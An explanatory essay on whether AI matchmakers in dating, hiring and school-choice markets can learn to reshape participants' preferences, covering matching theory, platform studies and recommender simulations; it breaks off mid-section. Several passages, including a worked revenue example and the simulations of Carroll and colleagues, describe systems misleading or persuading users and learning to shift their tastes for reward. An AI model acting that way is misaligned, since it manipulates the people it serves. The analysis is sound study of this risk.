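# Can AI matchmakers in two-sided markets learn to reshape both sides' preferences?

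## What an AI matchmaker does and what counts as changing a preference

In a two-sided market, such as hiring or dating, a match needs the consent of both parties. A matchmaker is the intermediary that decides or suggests the pairs. In the past this was a go-between or an employment agency, but now it is very often software run by a dating app, an online labour market or a ride-hailing company. Much of this software learns from data to predict what people on each side will do, and arranges introductions accordingly. Since people's preferences help to determine which introductions succeed, such a system might do better by changing those preferences than by taking them as fixed. The question is whether a system can learn to do that, and whether any has.

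Simulated recommenders trained for long-run reward shift simulated users' preferences when doing so increases that reward. Real platforms alter what participants do, and sometimes what they believe about one another. As of December 2026, however, no published study appears to show that a deployed matchmaker has learned to make lasting changes to both sides' tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats AI influence on preferences as a present problem. It cites a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users that shifted the emotions they expressed, a study in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, and research on recommenders that make people's consumption more alike, but none of these shows a change in tastes for partners, employers or drivers.

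### What the matchmaker controls

A matchmaker's strongest control is over whose profiles each person sees and how high they appear on the list, because nobody can accept a partner they never see. It can also attach a score or a label to a profile, send a message about it, or put a price or bonus on accepting it. Dating apps have recently been adding features that give advice. According to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026), Grindr's Edge, a $120-a-month tier, evaluates how compatible two profiles are and recommends dates, and Hinge suggests conversation starters. Ride-hailing companies rely more on fares and bonuses.

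*Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes the matchmaker at CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had over 1.5 million users. The company trains four models on registration details and usage logs and updates them daily. They predict whether a user (usually a man) will log in, whether he will like a given woman, whether she will log in, and whether she will like him back. The system multiplies the four probabilities to estimate the chance of a match. If he logs in with probability 0.5 and would like her with probability 0.2, and she logs in with probability 0.6 and would return the like with probability 0.1, the product is 0.006, or six matches per thousand recommendations. The system then shows each man a fixed number of the women with the highest products.

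The probabilities a system multiplies to rank candidates affect how many matches it produces. In a simulated market that Sekiya and colleagues built from CoupLink's predictions, ranking women by the man's probability of liking them produced about 4.2 likes and 0.22 matches per man per day. Ranking by the full product produced about 3.5 likes and 0.35 matches. The people and their inclinations were the same in both runs.

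Other matchmakers also learn from records of behaviour, such as applications and hires or accepted and completed trips. Engineers commonly call the resulting estimates preferences. *MODE* (2026), for example, tests a recommendation method on data from a large dating platform and derives "preferences" on one side from clicks on "like" or "nope", and on the other from clicks on "thank" or "sorry". The term is a reasonable shorthand for prediction, but such clicks are a poor guide to what anyone wants. As Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz point out in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a click also reflects an item's position on the screen, the way the screen frames it, and popularity that the recommender may have created.

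### Choice, belief and taste

Suppose Aya, who is 34, has used a dating app for a year and skipped every man over 40. In April she starts replying to them. Has the app changed her preferences?

It depends on what moved. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that a man over 40 would suit her, *g* the value to her of one who does, *c* the cost of a wasted evening, and *b* any reward the app attaches to replying. A reply is then worth

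*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c* + *b*

and she replies when this exceeds the value of moving on to the next profile, which can be set at zero. With *p* = 0.1, *g* = 10, *c* = 2 and no reward, a reply is worth −0.8, and she skips. There are several ways to get her over the line:

- The app offers a bonus worth 1 for each reply. The total rises to 0.2. Only her choice has changed. The same goes if the app stops showing her younger men, which makes moving on less attractive.
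- The app displays a high compatibility score, and she raises *p* to 0.4. The total is now 2.8. Her belief has changed, and her choice with it.
- She comes to care more for the kind of relationship that an older man who suits her would offer, and *g* rises to 25. With *p* still at 0.1, the total is 0.7. This is a change of taste, meaning a change in what she would want given full information, and the term preference shift is best kept for it.

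Different observations distinguish these cases. If she goes back to skipping when the bonus ends or the younger men reappear, the app had changed only her choices. If she goes back once the company tells her that the score was false, the app had changed a belief. If she keeps replying after the company ends the bonus, restores the old list and corrects the score, her taste may have changed.

A profile label and a search filter can substantially redirect a marriage market without changing anyone's preferences. *Happy Birthday?* (Otani, 2026) uses records from IBJ, a Japanese marriage platform whose services accounted for about 3.4% of the country's marriages in 2024. On a member's birthday, the platform raises the age on their profile by one year and updates no other verified attribute. Some members' age filters then start to exclude that person, while others start to include them. Applications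 often rose slightly after a birthday, but they shifted from younger suitors to older ones. For women, the number of applications that led to an accepted proposal fell at nine of the ten ages from 31 to 40, by about 22% at age 35. A man who has set his age limit at 35 no longer finds a woman who has just turned 36, even though his taste hasn't changed. The displayed age is accurate, so the platform isn't deceiving anyone, but Otani cannot fully separate suitors' response to the new age from changes in whose profiles they saw.

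A change in behavior can persist after an intervention ends even if people's tastes haven't changed, because the intervention may have retrained the recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that temporarily boosted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to users who already liked celebrity content but had rarely been shown it, and whose reactions during the campaign retrained the system. Ending the bonus is therefore not enough to test whether Aya's taste has changed. If the app has meanwhile learned that she replies to men over 40, it will keep sending them and her replies will continue for that reason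 alone, so the test also has to hold the list fixed.

Even then, she may simply have learned from six dates with older men that she enjoys their company. In that case, *p* has risen on good evidence, and correcting a false score will not lower it. Boutilier and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that some of what people call the construction of preferences is really a change in what the user knows.

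Philosophers and economists have argued over how far this reduction goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences separates changes that come from new beliefs from changes in a person's basic evaluations. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model of belief-driven change, the value a person puts on each fully described state of the world stays fixed, and learning a fact changes only how likely the person thinks each state is. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in the same year that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, income and information, could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. If this were true of all behavior, a matchmaker could change people's choices and beliefs but never their tastes. According to the encyclopedia entry, however, models of belief-driven change work only under fairly strong constraints, and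 things like self-restraint or the refinement of taste are hard to describe without real change in what people value. That seems right, but some of the change that remains after the bonus ends, the list is restored and the score is corrected may still come from honest learning, so the remaining change is an upper bound on the change in taste.

One category of change can also lead to another over time. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) stresses that behaviour and preference cause each other, so a nudge that at first alters only what a person clicks can later change what they like. Aya may accept the bonus in April and, as a result, have a different idea of a good partner by December.

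### Influence, incentive and learning

We need separate evidence for each of three questions: whether a matchmaker can influence people, whether doing so would raise its objective, and whether it has learned to do so.

IBJ's birthday update influences who marries whom, but no algorithm chose it for that purpose. The sleep campaign had a large effect opposite to the one its designers intended. Both cases establish that a platform can produce such effects, but they provide no evidence about a system that tries to produce them.

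CoupLink's formula multiplies the probability that the man likes the woman by the probability that she likes him back, so a matchmaker could gain from changing either side's preferences and would gain most from changing both. Doubling both probabilities quadruples the expected matches. Sekiya and colleagues also score recommendations by "effective dates", a measure that assumes a woman with several matches in a day pursues only one of them. Each match counts for about 0.95 of a date if she expects 0.1 matches, but only about 0.43 if she expects two. By that measure, a platform would also gain if its users' tastes spread out so that fewer of them wanted the same few people.

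CoupLink did not try to change tastes, however. The research team capped the number of likes or matches that the system could direct at any one woman, which changes only exposure, and the analysis treats the four probabilities as known. A system that ranks tomorrow's list by tomorrow's expected matches has no term for how the list affects what people will want next year, but a learner that maximises reward over a long horizon has an incentive to account for that effect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this incentive in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

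Preference change is hard to measure because the same platform logs can have several explanations. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) observes that when a recommender keeps retraining on its own users, it becomes difficult to tell whether the system has learned about the users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that serve its objective. If a company's predictions for Aya improved between April and December, the company could not tell from that alone which of these had happened.

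The baseline is the path a participant's preferences would have taken without the matchmaker's influence, and in a two-sided market those preferences may change anyway. *Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating* (2026) models how often men and women initiate contact when each side responds to the other. A modest initial difference can widen through that feedback alone, with no lasting push from outside. Anyone comparing such a market before and after a new algorithm arrived could easily mistake this drift for the algorithm's effect. Convincing evidence of learned influence would need comparable markets under systems with different objectives, and a measure of taste other than clicks. Whole markets are the right unit to compare because a change in how women reply alters what men experience, including men in the control group. CoupLink's trial partly did this by introducing the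 cap in one region of Japan and using two others for comparison, though it measured likes, matches and messages rather than tastes.

### When people arrive without settled preferences

Such influence is not always harmful. Many people have no ranking of their options because they have not met the candidates or worked in the firms, and a good recommendation helps them find out what suits them. Matching theory usually assumes that people already have a ranking. Even a strategy-proof rule, under which no participant can gain by misreporting their ranking, takes that ranking as given.

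Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, calculate how much that help is worth. In their model, an option's value to a person is (1 − ρ) × quality + ρ × fit. Quality is the same for everyone, fit depends on the particular person and option, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much people's preferences differ. A public ranking reveals quality, and a personal recommendation reveals both quality and fit. People choose one at a time, based on what they can see.

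With unlimited supply, as with films, public rankings and personal recommendations both help. But when there are as many options as people and each option can go to only one person, which is closer to marriage or a single vacancy, a public ranking doesn't change average welfare. It affects who gets the best options, but the total quality handed out is the same. Personal recommendations still raise the average, because people stop competing for the same few options and take ones that suit them. In a large market of *n* people, perfect information about fit adds roughly ρ × σ × √(2 ln *n*) to average welfare, where σ is the spread of fit across pairs. For a thousand people, with ρ at 0.5 and σ at 1, the gain is about 1.9 units, or nearly twice the spread of fit. If the signal contains as much noise as fit has variation, the gain is still about 1.3.

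So a system that steers Aya towards an older man who would suit her can benefit her and also free a younger man for somebody else. But Besbes and colleagues assume that true values are fixed and that the platform reveals information without any aims of its own, and in their main model the options do not choose back. When they let sellers set prices, the sellers capture nearly all the gain unless supply exceeds demand. Most importantly, a recommendation in this model can only correct a belief. It brings *p* closer to the truth and does not change *g*, so the model supports informing people but does not address reshaping them.

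Manipulation by the matchmaker, by contrast, is influence that serves the matchmaker's objective and that the participant would reject if they understood it. If the app promotes men over 40 to Aya because they renew their subscriptions more often, but tells her the reason is compatibility, she has an obvious reason to object. The test is harder to apply if she had no prior view about older men. Some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and that how the question is asked influences the result. If so, there may be no single answer to what Aya would want given full information, because her preference would depend partly on the order in which she learned the facts and met the men.

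## Deferred acceptance: what strategy-proofness protects and what it leaves open

Matching theory studies which pairs to form, given everyone's rankings. Its best-known method is deferred acceptance, which clearinghouses have used to assign new doctors to American hospitals and children to schools in Boston and New York. The rule is strategy-proof for one side of the market, but this doesn't protect people on that side from a matchmaker that can change what people want. Such a matchmaker can follow the rule exactly and still profit from the change.

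### How the procedure works

Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper, describe the rule as a courtship between men and women. Everybody ranks the people on the other side and may leave off anyone they would refuse to marry. When the men propose, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Each man proposes to the first woman on his list.
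2. Each woman keeps the best acceptable man who has proposed to her and rejects the rest. She does not accept him yet.
3. Each man who has just been turned down proposes to the next woman on his list.
4. Each woman compares any new proposers with the man she is holding, keeps the best of them and rejects the rest.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no rejected man has anyone left to ask. Each woman then marries the man she is holding.

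No man proposes to the same woman twice, so the procedure must end. The result is also stable. If John prefers Mary to his wife, he must have proposed to Mary earlier, and she must have rejected him for someone she liked better. Women switch only to men they prefer, so Mary prefers her husband to John and would not leave him for John.

A market can have several stable matchings, and the side that proposes gets the one it likes best. Call a woman possible for a man if at least one stable matching pairs them. Suppose that men propose, that no man has yet been rejected by a woman who is possible for him, and that Mary now rejects John because she prefers Peter, who has also proposed to her. Any woman Peter likes better than Mary has already rejected him, so none of them is possible for him. If a stable matching paired Mary with John, Peter would therefore have a partner he likes less than Mary.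 Peter and Mary would then prefer each other to their partners, so the matching would not be stable after all. Mary was therefore never possible for John. The same reasoning applies to every rejection, so each man ends up with the best partner he has in any stable matching.

Take a market of two men and two women whose rankings are opposed:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | w1 | w2 |
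| m2 | w2 | w1 |
| w1 | m2 | m1 |
| w2 | m1 | m2 |

When the men propose, m1 proposes to w1 and m2 to w2. Each woman has one proposal, so the procedure stops after one round. Both men get their first choice and both women get their second. When the women propose, the women get their first choices instead. Both matchings are stable. Gale and Shapley open their paper with the same pattern of preferences between colleges and applicants, and suggest favouring the applicants because colleges exist for students and not the other way round.

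### What strategy-proofness promises

Write *P* for the complete set of true rankings, *P*ᵢ for participant *i*'s own ranking and *P*₋ᵢ for everyone else's. Let φᵢ(*P*) be the partner the rule gives *i* when everybody reports honestly. In the definition of Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, a rule is strategy-proof for *i* if, for every *P* and every false list *P*′ᵢ,

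φᵢ(*P*) ≽ᵢ φᵢ(*P*′ᵢ, *P*₋ᵢ)

where ≽ᵢ means "at least as good, by *i*'s true ranking". Whatever the others report, honesty gets *i* a partner at least as good as any lie would.

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that proposes. Under the Boston rule, which that city's schools used until 2005, a school's acceptances are final in each round. A child rejected by a popular school may find that their second choice has already filled up, so listing a safer school first can be the better strategy. Under deferred acceptance, no acceptance is final until the end, so a late proposal competes on equal terms with an early one. A child can therefore list a long shot first without hurting their chances at the schools further down the list.

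That is the intuition, but the proof takes more work, because one man's lie can set off a chain of rejections that comes back to him. Roth (1982) proves the result in *The Economics of Matching* for a market with equal numbers on both sides, where everyone must marry. He supposes that a man does at least as well by lying as by being honest, then shows that the man gets the same partner either way.

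- Whatever partner a lie wins him, he could also win her by putting her first on his list. It is enough to consider lies of that kind.
- If such a lie doesn't hurt him, it doesn't hurt any other man either. Nobody has to go further down his list than before, so no woman hears from a man who would not have proposed to her in the honest run.
- The honest run ends when the last woman without a proposal finally gets one. She has had only one suitor. In the run with the lie nobody else can propose to her, so she marries the same man.
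- Now work backwards. Take a man who proposed to his eventual wife one round earlier, and consider the best of the men she turned down. This runner-up found his own wife later in the run, so by the previous step he marries the same woman despite the lie. To reach her he must again have proposed to the first man's wife and lost. Only the first man could have beaten him, so the first man's marriage is unchanged too. (If she turned nobody down, she had one suitor and the previous step already covers her.)

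Repeating the last step eventually reaches the liar, whose wife is also the same.

### Why no stable rule protects both sides

The women have no such protection. In the earlier market with opposed rankings, w1 prefers m2 but gets m1 when the men propose. If she lists only m2, she rejects m1, who then proposes to w2. Since w2 prefers m1 to m2, she rejects m2, who then proposes to w1. So w1 gets her first choice by falsely reporting that m1 is unacceptable.

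Choosing a different stable rule would not help. Under the true rankings this market has only two stable matchings, one that the men prefer and one that the women prefer, and a stable rule has to pick one of them. If it picks the men's, w1 can list m2 alone. The women's matching is then the only one that is stable for the submitted lists, so any stable rule must pick it. If the rule picks the women's matching, m1 can do the same by listing w1 alone. Either way somebody gains by lying, which illustrates Roth's theorem that no stable rule makes honesty the best policy for everyone. Roth's proof uses three men and three women because everybody in that model has to marry, so a lie can only reorder a list, not shorten it.

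If stability doesn't matter, honesty for everyone is easy to achieve. In Roth's example, the first man takes the woman he likes best, the second chooses from those who remain, and so on. The women have no reason to lie because their rankings don't affect the outcome. Deferred acceptance with men proposing also limits what women can gain by lying, since no woman benefits from misreporting her first choice. In the deferred acceptance example, w1 truthfully ranked m2 first and lied only about m1.

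The guarantee is weaker still when one side takes several partners. No stable procedure makes honesty a dominant strategy for colleges that admit many students, even if the colleges do the proposing. Roth (1985) showed this in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, correcting the 1982 paper's claim that its arguments carried over almost unchanged to such colleges. In a labour market where each firm hires several people, a stable rule can therefore give this protection to the workers but not to the firms.

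### Persuasion under a rule that nobody breaks

Consider a market where m1 and w1 rank each other first, as do m2 and w2. When the men propose, all four get their first choice. Suppose the matchmaker earns 6 from each of these pairs but would earn 10 from each of the alternatives, m1 with w2 and m2 with w1, perhaps because those pairs would buy more of its services. Suppose also that it follows its announced rule (operators that break their own rule pose a separate problem) but can persuade people to swap their first and second choices.

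Persuading m1 alone does not change the final matching. He proposes to w2, but she also receives a proposal from m2, whom she prefers. She rejects m1, who then proposes to w1, and the original pairs form again.

If the matchmaker persuades both m1 and w2, both men propose to w2, who now keeps m1 and rejects m2. Then m2 proposes to w1, who has no other offer and accepts him. The men have swapped partners, and revenue has risen from 12 to 20. If persuasion costs *c* per person, the matchmaker gains when 20 − 2*c* exceeds 12, which means *c* is below 4. To prevent this, an influence budget, which caps how far a system may shift people's preferences, would have to make the persuasion impossible or unprofitable.

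The other combinations work out as follows when everyone reports honestly:

| Who swaps their two choices | Pairs that form | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or any one person | Original | 12 |
| m1 and w2, or m2 and w1 | Crossed | 20 |
| m1 and m2 | Crossed | 20 |
| w1 and w2 | Original | 12 |
| m1 and w1, or m2 and w2 | Original | 12 |

To cross the pairs, the matchmaker has to change the preferences of at least one person in each original couple. Otherwise at least one couple still want each other most, and no stable rule can separate them. Persuading both women makes the crossed matching stable, but the original matching remains stable too, and deferred acceptance selects the original when the men propose because the men prefer it. If the women proposed, persuading both women would work, but persuading both men would not.

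The women can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, and this changes the outcome in two of these cases, once against the matchmaker and once in its favour. After the matchmaker has persuaded both men, the market again has the opposed rankings of the earlier example, and w1 can undo the scheme by listing m1 alone. She rejects m2, who goes to w2 and displaces m1, who then goes to w1. She has no such defence when the matchmaker has persuaded m1 and w2, because those two now rank each other first. Persuading both women does cross the pairs if w1 then realises she can get m2 by listing only him.

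All four people have moved from their first choice to their second, judged by their original rankings. Under the new rankings, m1 and w2 have their first choices, but m2 and w1, whom nobody persuaded, have lost the partners they wanted and can do nothing about it. The crossed matching is stable under these new rankings, so an auditor who checked it against the submitted lists would find no pair who would both rather be with each other. The auditor would need the rankings from before the persuasion to see that both original couples would have preferred to stay together.

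None of this violates strategy-proofness, which guarantees only that, for any fixed set of true rankings, a man can do no better by lying than by reporting honestly. The guarantee still holds after the matchmaker alters the rankings. Once m1 prefers w2, he can do no better than to say so. But the matchmaker profits by changing the true rankings themselves, which strategy-proofness does not rule out. If anything, the guarantee helps the matchmaker, because a man who reports honestly will report his altered ranking, and the algorithm will use it to produce the match.

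A false compatibility score or a bonus could also lead m1 to rank w2 first without changing anyone's tastes, and he would be right to report that ranking. The example assumes that the matchmaker has access to the rankings and that its persuasion always works. It shows that a matchmaker following a strategy-proof rule can have a reason to influence both sides, but not that any system has learned to do so.

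### When being wanted makes someone more attractive

Rankings can also shift without a matchmaker trying to shift them. *Two Sided Matching with Endogenous Preferences* (Antler, 2014) models a market in which participants see one another's submitted lists and become more attractive to those they rank highly. This assumption has some experimental support. Antler cites psychology experiments in which people who were shown false evidence that another participant liked them then judged that participant more favourably. These experiments also suggest that a matchmaker could exploit the effect if it controls what each side hears about the other's interest.

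The effect can undermine deferred acceptance even if every participant acts sensibly. In Antler's example there are three men and three women. Everyone ranks m1 or w1 first, and those two marry each other. Each of the other four would like one particular person more if that person ranked them first, but none of the four is ranked first by anyone. As a result, m2 prefers w3 to w2, and w3 prefers m2 to m3. But his submitted list puts w2 above w3, and hers puts m3 above m2, so deferred acceptance pairs m2 with w2 and m3 with w3. If only m2 changes his list and proposes to w3, she rejects him because her list still ranks m3 higher. Neither m2 nor w3 can get the match they prefer by changing their list alone, and the same is true of m3 and w2.

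This could not happen with fixed rankings, because honesty would be the men's best strategy whatever the women did, and an honest m2 would have listed w3 above w2. Here his ranking depends on what w2 submits. If she had put him first, he would have preferred her, so listing her above w3 is not clearly a mistake. Antler proves that in markets with at least three people on each side, for every stable rule, there are preferences of this kind under which participants can settle on an unstable matching.

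A proposer whose own ranking is fixed still does best by reporting it honestly, and if every proposer's ranking is fixed, every equilibrium is stable. Where firms care little about how applicants rank them but applicants care how firms rank them, letting the firms propose would solve the problem, at least when each firm hires one person. Antler also offers a modified procedure for cases in which both sides' preferences respond to how others rank them. Each man submits a full list, each woman names at most one man she would accept, and the procedure treats every other man as unacceptable to her. A man then does best to behave as though every woman had named him, and a woman can get a particular man by naming him whenever he prefers her to his current partner. Every equilibrium is then stable under the resulting rankings, provided that being wanted never makes anyone less attractive and that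 how a man compares two women depends only on what those two submit. When rankings are fixed, the modified procedure is still strategy-proof for the men.

Keeping the lists private is the simpler remedy, but Antler points out that outcomes still reveal part of them. A student admitted from a waiting list knows that the school preferred others. Antler's model also rules out using the revelation principle, a standard tool of economic design that lets a designer consider only rules that ask people directly for their preferences, because preferences that change with the rule leave no fixed preference to ask for.

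In this model the influence comes from the participants' own statements, and the planner wants only a stable result. Whether tastes change is also debatable, because Antler motivates the model partly with embarrassment. Bob may find it harder to justify to his parents why he is marrying Alice if she has publicly ranked him low. That makes the match worse for him without changing what he looks for in a partner.

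### When predictions shape the rankings

Many people rank their options using forecasts, which someone on the other side of the market may have reason to distort. *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation* (Ionescu, Du and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in school choice. One of its real examples is SmartChoice, a system tested with focus groups in 2008 that predicted how a child would develop at each school. In the paper's model, students use such predictions to rank schools, a rule assigns each student to a school, and the students' results become data for the next year's predictions. Because the same schools return each year to face new students, a school can affect future rankings by how it treats its current students.

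In Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, a school can raise any student to level 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Its payoff is the student's final level minus a cost, by default 0.95 for each level of improvement. A student who arrives at level 4 is worth 5 − 0.95 = 4.05 to the school, while one who arrives at level 0 is worth only 5 − 4.75 = 0.25. If the school helps its weakest students only to level 4.8, it loses 0.01 on each of them, but next year's weak students see a lower forecast and may put the school further down their lists. Stronger students can then take those places. Ionescu and colleagues call this an adversarial interaction attack, and they call a system "interaction-proof" if schools never gain from such an attack.

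Deferred acceptance is not interaction-proof. When there were as many places as students and a lottery set the schools' priorities, a school that attacked while the others behaved normally raised its payoff by more than 50%. The gain disappeared when students chose in order of their entry level, because a school no longer needed to drive weak students away to attract strong ones. The attack raised the school's payoff more when forecasts were more accurate and students trusted them more. Under two of the other rules Ionescu and colleagues tested, the attack brought no significant gain when forecasts had 10% noise and students gave them only half the weight. A later version, *Strategic Behavior in Two-sided Matching Markets with Recommendation-enhanced Preference-formation* (2023), proves in a simplified setting that the attack can raise a school's payoff, and that the gain grows with accuracy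 and trust.

Once one school attacks, its rival does better by attacking harder. In a market of two schools, both ended up giving their weakest students no help, and both were worse off than when neither attacked. The average student's final level fell by 43.2%, and the entire loss was among students who arrived at level 0.

The students in this simulation always rank schools truthfully by what they expect from them, since a strategy-proof rule gives them no reason to misreport, but the forecast has already influenced those expectations. They are not deceived in any simple sense, because the attacking school really does help weak students less. Their tastes don't change either, since they want good results throughout. A matchmaker that ran the forecasting system could influence students more easily than the schools can, because it could skew the predictions without first treating anyone worse.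 Ionescu and colleagues did not model that case.

### Whether people and language models report honestly

Strategy-proofness means that honesty is best for participants, but it doesn't ensure that they are honest. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski cite experiments, surveys and records from real clearinghouses in which a significant share of people misreport their preferences under deferred acceptance, even though the organisers advise them to be honest. One explanation is that people find it hard to see that honesty is best. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that whenever a participant makes a choice, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of lying. People can then recognise that honesty is best without working through everything that others might do. An ascending auction meets the standard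 because a bidder only has to decide whether to stay in or drop out.

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski prove that no stable matching rule is obviously strategy-proof in general, for either side. Exceptions arise when one side's rankings are similar enough. If all the women rank the men in the same order, for example, the men can choose in turn. Otherwise participants have to take the guarantee partly on trust, so a matchmaker can mislead them more easily than it can change what they want. In the market where everyone agreed, it could tell m1 that w1 was out of his reach and that he should list w2 first, and tell m2 that w2 was out of his reach and that he should list w1 first. If both men believed it, m1 would match with w2 and m2 with w1, and revenue would rise to 20 without any change in preferences.

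Software that submits rankings on people's behalf might be harder to mislead about the rule than people are. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested this with two language models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five proposers and five receivers. The prompt gave each proposing agent its own true ranking and everyone else's. It also included an explanation of the rule, without its name or any mention that honesty was best. The agent then submitted a ranking. They ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, set of rankings and story (jobs, high schools or nurseries).

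Under deferred acceptance, the agents reported their rankings honestly 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in an earlier experiment with the same instructions and similar markets. This comparison covers the two sets of rankings for which lying could help under a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which gives up some stability to get proposers better matches and is not strategy-proof. People were more honest under the variant (about 70%) than under the original rule, while the agents were less honest (87%). Under the Boston rule, where lying often helps, the agents lied frequently and often got a better match by doing so. Lying under the efficiency-adjusted variant frequently left them worse off.

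So the agents mostly followed the incentives. Gemini reported honestly in only about 70–90% of cases under top trading cycles, another strategy-proof rule, in which proposers exchange their priorities at different schools or firms. Agents were also less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, even though the formal problem was identical. This difference was most visible with GPT. Some of the honesty may also come from the models' training data, since they named the rules and their dominant strategies in their reasoning without being prompted.

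In this experiment, the prompt gave the agent its ranking, and the score measured only whether the agent's list matched it. An agent acting for a real person would first have to work out that person's ranking. A matchmaker could alter the ranking by influencing the person beforehand, or distort the agent's estimate of it by supplying the information the agent relied on. In either case, the agent could report an altered ranking with near-perfect honesty.

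## Simulated recommenders that learn to move their users' tastes

Training a system on rewards encourages it to change people's preferences only if its choices can affect those preferences and the change increases later rewards. Most theory about learning in matching markets assumes that the system's choices can't affect preferences. Simulations of recommenders have dropped this assumption, and some of the simulated systems learn to change users' tastes. Nearly all of this work concerns content feeds, though, where only the user has to accept a recommendation.

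### Learning preferences that stay fixed

In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019) study employers who don't yet know how good each worker is. They build on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and has to balance trying options out against using the best one so far. Here the options are workers, who know which employers they prefer and take the best offer they get.

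In their simplest scheme, each employer tries every worker a set number of times and ranks the workers by average results. A platform then runs deferred acceptance on those rankings, with the employers proposing, and keeps the resulting matching for good. Regret measures what the learning costs. For employer *i* over *n* rounds, it is

*n* × μᵢ(*i*'s best stable partner) − *i*'s expected total reward

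where μᵢ(*j*) is the average value of worker *j* to employer *i*. If the number of trials is well chosen, regret grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

One employer's ignorance of its own preferences can hurt another employer. Suppose the first employer slightly prefers worker A to worker B, the second strongly prefers B, and both workers prefer the first employer. If the first employer mistakenly ranks B first, it gets B and the second employer gets A. The number of trials needed to avoid this mistake grows with the inverse square of the difference in how much the first employer values the two workers, so halving the difference quadruples the trials.

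None of this gives the platform a reason to influence anyone. The value μᵢ(*j*) is constant, and trying out a worker only improves the employer's estimate of it, so only beliefs change in this market. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025) still treats preferences as something for employers to discover.

Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback*, study a platform that must learn the preferences of both sides. Like Lyft and TaskRabbit, it sets payments as well as pairs. They evaluate it by Subset Instability, the most that any group of participants could gain in total by leaving the platform's arrangement and matching among themselves. This equals the subsidy the platform would have to pay to stop people leaving. With *N* participants, at most *n* of whom arrive in any round,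 the platform can keep total Subset Instability over *T* rounds from growing faster than about *N*√(*nT*). If participants fall into a small number of types, the number of types replaces *N*, and learning is much faster.

With fixed preferences, the platform can lower this score only by finding better pairs or payments. If it could change preferences, it could also lower the score by making people prefer the partners it had already given them, and the score would fall to zero either way.

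Two papers from 2022 let preferences change over time. *Competing Bandits in Time Varying Matching Markets* (Muthirayan, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2022) shows that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of changes. *Decentralized Competing Bandits in Non-Stationary Matching Markets* (2022) deals with gradual change, which makes old data misleading. In both papers, the learner has to keep up with the changes but cannot cause them.

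### When a shift pays

Suppose a recommender's choices affect users' tastes. It can show a familiar type of option, which earns 5 per round, or a new type, which earns 4. Showing the new type has a 0.3 chance of shifting the user's taste, after which the new type earns 8 in every later round.

A myopic learner, which maximises only the next reward, compares 4 with 5 and never tries the new type. Over two rounds, trying it first and then showing whichever type earns more yields

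4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.9

against 10 for showing the familiar type twice. Over three rounds it yields

4 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 10 = 15.8

against 15. The attempt costs 1 at the start and adds 0.9 on average to each later round, so it pays as soon as there are two later rounds in which to collect.

Engineers often control how far ahead a learner plans with a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for each round of delay. In this example, with no fixed end, trying the new type increases the total discounted reward once the factor exceeds about 0.53. Simulations of long-horizon recommenders often use values much closer to 1.

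The system can learn to change tastes without being told to, as long as showing the new type now tends to produce more reward later. The same calculation applies to a user who has a 0.3 chance of already liking the new type without knowing it. In that case the recommender would be helping the user discover an existing taste, but a system that learns only from rewards has no basis for treating the two cases differently.

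Mutual consent makes it harder to recover the reward given up in trying to shift tastes. Suppose the higher reward requires one person on each side to shift, and each does so independently with probability 0.3. The chance that both shift is 0.09, and each later round gains only 0.27 on average. A single attempt then increases the expected total reward only if there are at least five rounds in all.

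### How Carroll and colleagues simulated a change of taste

The simulation by Carroll and colleagues gives a recommender this kind of opportunity. Each user's taste and each item of content are represented as directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. At each step the recommender shows a mix of content, and the user picks an item, usually one that fits their taste. Users' tastes start clustered around 130°.

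The users' tastes then change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users expect future feeds to contain items like the most common ones in the current feed, and they drift towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy. The drift is gradual because users put a weight of 0.9 on their present taste.

Carroll and colleagues then gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' tastes. They made simulated users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80° and especially near 270°. These users more reliably pick items that fit their tastes, which raises engagement.

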